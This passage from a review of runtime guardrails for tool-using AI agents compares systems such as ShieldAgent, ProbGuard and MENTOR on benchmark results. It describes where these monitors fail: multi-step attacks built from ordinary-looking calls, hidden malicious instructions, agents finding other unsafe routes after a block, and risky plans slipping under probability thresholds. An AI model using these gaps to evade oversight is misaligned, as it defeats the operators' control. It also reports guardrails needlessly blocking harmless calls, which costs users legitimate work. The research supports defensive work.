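Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on recorded runs of a web agent in six environments, including a shop and a code-hosting site. It classified about 91% of the runs correctly and falsely flagged 4.8% of the safe ones. It took just over 30 seconds per run. GPT-4o, prompted with the whole policy to judge each run, took six or seven seconds but was right only about 75% of the time.

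Results were weaker when ShieldAgent checked each step of a live agent's work and gave it feedback. The table shows the share of successfully completed tasks that also complied with the policies.

| Environment | No guardrail | ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | 22.8% | 50.7% |
| Customer records | 36.0% | 55.9% |
| Discussion forum | 45.9% | 60.2% |
| Shopping | 46.8% | 65.3% |
| Website management | 53.2% | 68.4% |
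| Maps | 67.9% | 80.5% |

These are large improvements, but on the code-hosting site almost half of the completed tasks still broke a policy. The agent had to turn the feedback into a compliant action, which is harder than classifying a recorded run. The measure also leaves out unfinished tasks, so it doesn't show how many tasks the guardrail stopped the agent from finishing.

### Forecasting a violation

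A rule that checks only the next action may intervene too late if danger builds gradually. *ProbGuard* therefore learns how an agent usually behaves and forecasts whether it will break a rule. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The designer defines each state as a combination of answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen.

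The system then counts how often the agent moves from one state to another. In 31 of the 184 recorded moves from the kitchen with the stove off, the next state had the stove on, which gives a probability of 16.8%. The system uses all these probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards. It intervenes if this chance is below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.9, it would intervene if the chance were 0.86.

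The intervention can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. The table shows the results for a GPT-4o mini agent on SafeAgentBench.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour, but also most of the useful work. Warnings led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping the agent at θ = 0.5. But a warning does not override the agent, which could ignore it and continue with a low-probability plan.

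ProbGuard was also tested on predicting traffic violations and collisions in seven simulated driving scenarios. With θ = 0.3, it gave no false alarms in a separate set of safe runs. Its warnings came up to 15.8 seconds before the violation, but in three of the seven scenarios they came less than a second before. Raising θ to 0.5 gave earlier warnings in some scenarios, but it caused false alarms in 75% of the safe runs, and raising it to 0.7 caused them in every safe run.

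The setting without false alarms intervenes only when the predicted chance of a violation exceeds 70%. That threshold may be acceptable for a driver likely to run a red light, but it is far too high to catch a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster.

The learned probabilities are also unreliable for rare events. In the household tasks, the system adds one imaginary observation of every transition that the designer considers possible. If the agent has left a state 30 times and three next states are possible, a next state that never occurred gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%. In the driving scenarios, the system uses the raw counts, so a transition that never occurred gets a probability of zero. An estimate for these scenarios would take between 185 and 1,016 runs to be accurate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, but the tests used 30 per scenario.

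The checks add little delay. They took about a tenth of a second in driving. In the household tasks, the system could calculate the probabilities in advance and look them up in less than 50 milliseconds.

### Tracking procedures and unfinished duties

A guardrail that only forbids actions can leave an agent without guidance on how to proceed. *MENTOR*, published in October 2026, describes a guardrail that also suggests a next step. Its main example is a company's travel manual, which requires a distance check before any booking and bans flights under 500 kilometres. The manual allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available.

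Claude Opus 5 translates the manual into temporal logic, along with limits on details such as the class of travel. A program then treats the task as a game against the environment, as in the synthesis of a strict shield. It marks calls that might leave the agent unable to comply and calls that help complete an unfinished duty. While the agent works, another language model turns the agent's request and the tools' text replies into facts the program can use.

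If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the shield refuses the booking, shows the agent the relevant rule and suggests checking the distance. If the agent tries to book a business-class seat for a 700-kilometre trip that isn't urgent, the shield suggests the same flight in economy. It also refuses to let the agent end the task while the trip remains unbooked, which reduces the risk of omissions. In the main tests, the shield let the agent finish after 25 calls even if the trip was still unbooked.

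The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, succeeded on MANTRA, a benchmark of tasks governed by manuals. For AgentSpec, the researchers used MENTOR's translation method to write the rules. DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call.

| Task area | No guardrail | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62% | 34% | 71% | 80% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 48% | 47% | 54% | 78% |
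| Retail | 31% | 31% | 47% | 53% |
| Airline | 46% | 37% | 51% | 75% |

Part of the difference comes from agents that got stuck. In one airline task, DynaGuard misread a rule and blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches. In a business-class task, AgentSpec correctly blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs, but in five runs the agent failed to book any flight. A false block lowers these success rates only if it makes the task fail.

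MENTOR's advantage was smaller with a stronger agent. With the larger Qwen3.6, AgentSpec scored slightly higher than MENTOR in company operations (84% against 79%) and retail (51% against 49%), though these differences are within the margin of error. MENTOR raised the share of retail tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed in all five attempts from 21% to 40%, but most tasks still failed at least once.

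Sending suggestions as text added little delay, and the most expensive model used to interpret tool replies cost 0.3 to 1.2 cents per task. The greater difficulty is translating the manual correctly into rules. When Claude Sonnet wrote the rules instead of Opus 5, the share of company tasks that Qwen3-8B completed three times in a row fell from 64% to 34%.

A mistranslated rule is dangerous because the shield will enforce it as written. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. About 96% of the results were grammatical, but only 25% had the right meaning. Newer models are much better, but someone still has to check that the formal rules match the manual.

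### Harm spread over several calls

Some harmful plans consist entirely of calls that look ordinary. A transfer may be dangerous because of where the agent found the account number, and a deletion may be dangerous because nobody approved it. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested whether rules about the history of a task could detect such cases. Their five general rules require earlier approval for these types of action:

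- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- making a payment
- sending data outside
- changing the settings of a device

They applied the rules to existing records without running an agent. One set, STAC, contains 483 attacks, each a series of ordinary-looking tool calls that leads to a harmful one. Another comes from AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden malicious instructions.

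| Records | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 29.3% |

The AgentDojo records contain no approvals, so every payment broke the rule, whether or not the user wanted it. In effect, the rules only checked for risky types of action, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword search would have given the same results. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of normal runs. If one run in 100 were a successful attack, only about 1.2% of flagged runs would be attacks.

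More specific rules can do better if the records contain the necessary information. A rule could allow payments only to people the user has named, or limit how often a device may be switched on within six hours. Kekatos and colleagues recommend that benchmarks record approvals, times and other details that such rules need.

Early detection matters too, because some harm can't be undone. In AgentDojo, a rule flagged 52% of the successful attacks before the last harmful call, usually just one call ahead, and another 18% at that call. In STAC, most warnings came only at the final call, when an operator could still block that call but not undo the earlier ones.

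### Why blocking actions may not make a task safe

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviewed 38 studies and found runtime monitoring to be the most mature way to enforce rules. But the guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only the next action or a short sequence. The formally verified systems in the survey handled between 5 and 30 actions, while a long programming task can involve hundreds.

In one study of customer-service tasks, a guardrail blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. According to the survey, this was partly because the agents found other unsafe ways to do the tasks. An agent that gives up after a block has done nothing unsafe but hasn't completed its task, so the first figure can be high while the second is low. The longer a task runs, the more likely the guardrail is to miss at least one unsafe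 action.

The result comes from a single study, so it may not apply to other agents or tasks. Agent-C, another system in the survey, had the opposite effect by guiding the model to a compliant call while the model was still writing. GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. A guardrail that offers a safe alternative can help the agent, at least when the operator can describe what a compliant action looks like.

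The evidence for most of these systems is limited. The survey gave seven of its nine main claims the lowest of four certainty ratings, mainly because each rested on one or two studies in a narrow area.

### Checks in commercial agents

Meta also uses such checks. Its LlamaFirewall looks for malicious instructions, reviews the agent's written reasoning and scans the code the agent writes. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, LlamaFirewall reduced the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo by 90%, to 1.75%.

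Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also let users add their own checks through hooks, which can run a separate program before an action, after its result or before the agent finishes. *SkillSentry* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used hooks to keep these agents to written procedures for tasks such as economic analysis. The average success rate across 15 procedures rose by 24.1%, and results varied less between runs. The study tested reliability, not safety, but an operator could use the same hooks to require approval for large payments.

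An approval rule works only if the agent can't bypass it. AgentProof checks an agent's workflow before the agent starts. Of the 18 workflows it tested, 55% failed a rule about human approval. The operator can correct such a gap before any money is at risk, but only if the workflow is set in advance. An agent that chooses its own steps needs a check on every tool that can spend money.

### Could these guardrails recognise a long shot?

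To detect a high-stakes, low-probability plan, a guardrail needs information about what the agent is planning, how likely the plan is to succeed and how much is at stake. None of the four systems has all three.

| System | The agent's plan | Probabilities of outcomes | Size of the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Past actions and the next one | No | Only if a rule mentions an amount |
| ShieldAgent | Past actions and the next one | No | Only if a policy mentions an amount |
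| ProbGuard | A forecast from past behaviour | Yes, for unsafe states | No |
| MENTOR | Progress through the manual | No | Only if the manual mentions an amount |

AgentSpec, ShieldAgent and MENTOR could all make the agent ask the client before any investment above $50,000. But like a strict shield, they would then treat the all-or-nothing venture and a bond the same way, because the rule depends only on the size of the investment.

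ProbGuard forecasts the chance of staying safe, but it normally bases the forecast on the current state rather than the action the agent is about to take, so it can intervene too late. Suppose the designer marks the client's ruin as unsafe, and the venture leaves only a 0.1% chance of staying safe. The agent chose the venture in 5% of its past runs and a safe bond in the rest. Just before it chooses again, the predicted chance of staying safe is about 95%, so ProbGuard doesn't intervene even with θ = 0.9. The prediction falls to 0.1% only after the agent has spent the money.

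The designer could fix this by including the proposed investment in the state description. The system would then need to recognise an unfamiliar venture as similar to ones in its records. A plan with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge loss would still pass, because its 99.99% chance of safety is above every threshold tested.

A system that reads the agent's reasoning, as LlamaFirewall does, could detect a gamble before the first payment, but only if the agent wrote down its real plan and the reviewer could judge the plan's odds of success.

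The scores in this section come from tests of accidents, attacks and broken rules, so they are weak evidence of how well guardrails stop risky bets. A more direct test would offer an agent pairs of investments that cost the same but have very different odds of paying off, such as a $1 million bond and a $1 million venture. A guardrail that blocked both would be enforcing a spending limit. One that could recognise a long shot would allow the bond and block the venture, including when the agent had to work out the odds from company documents.
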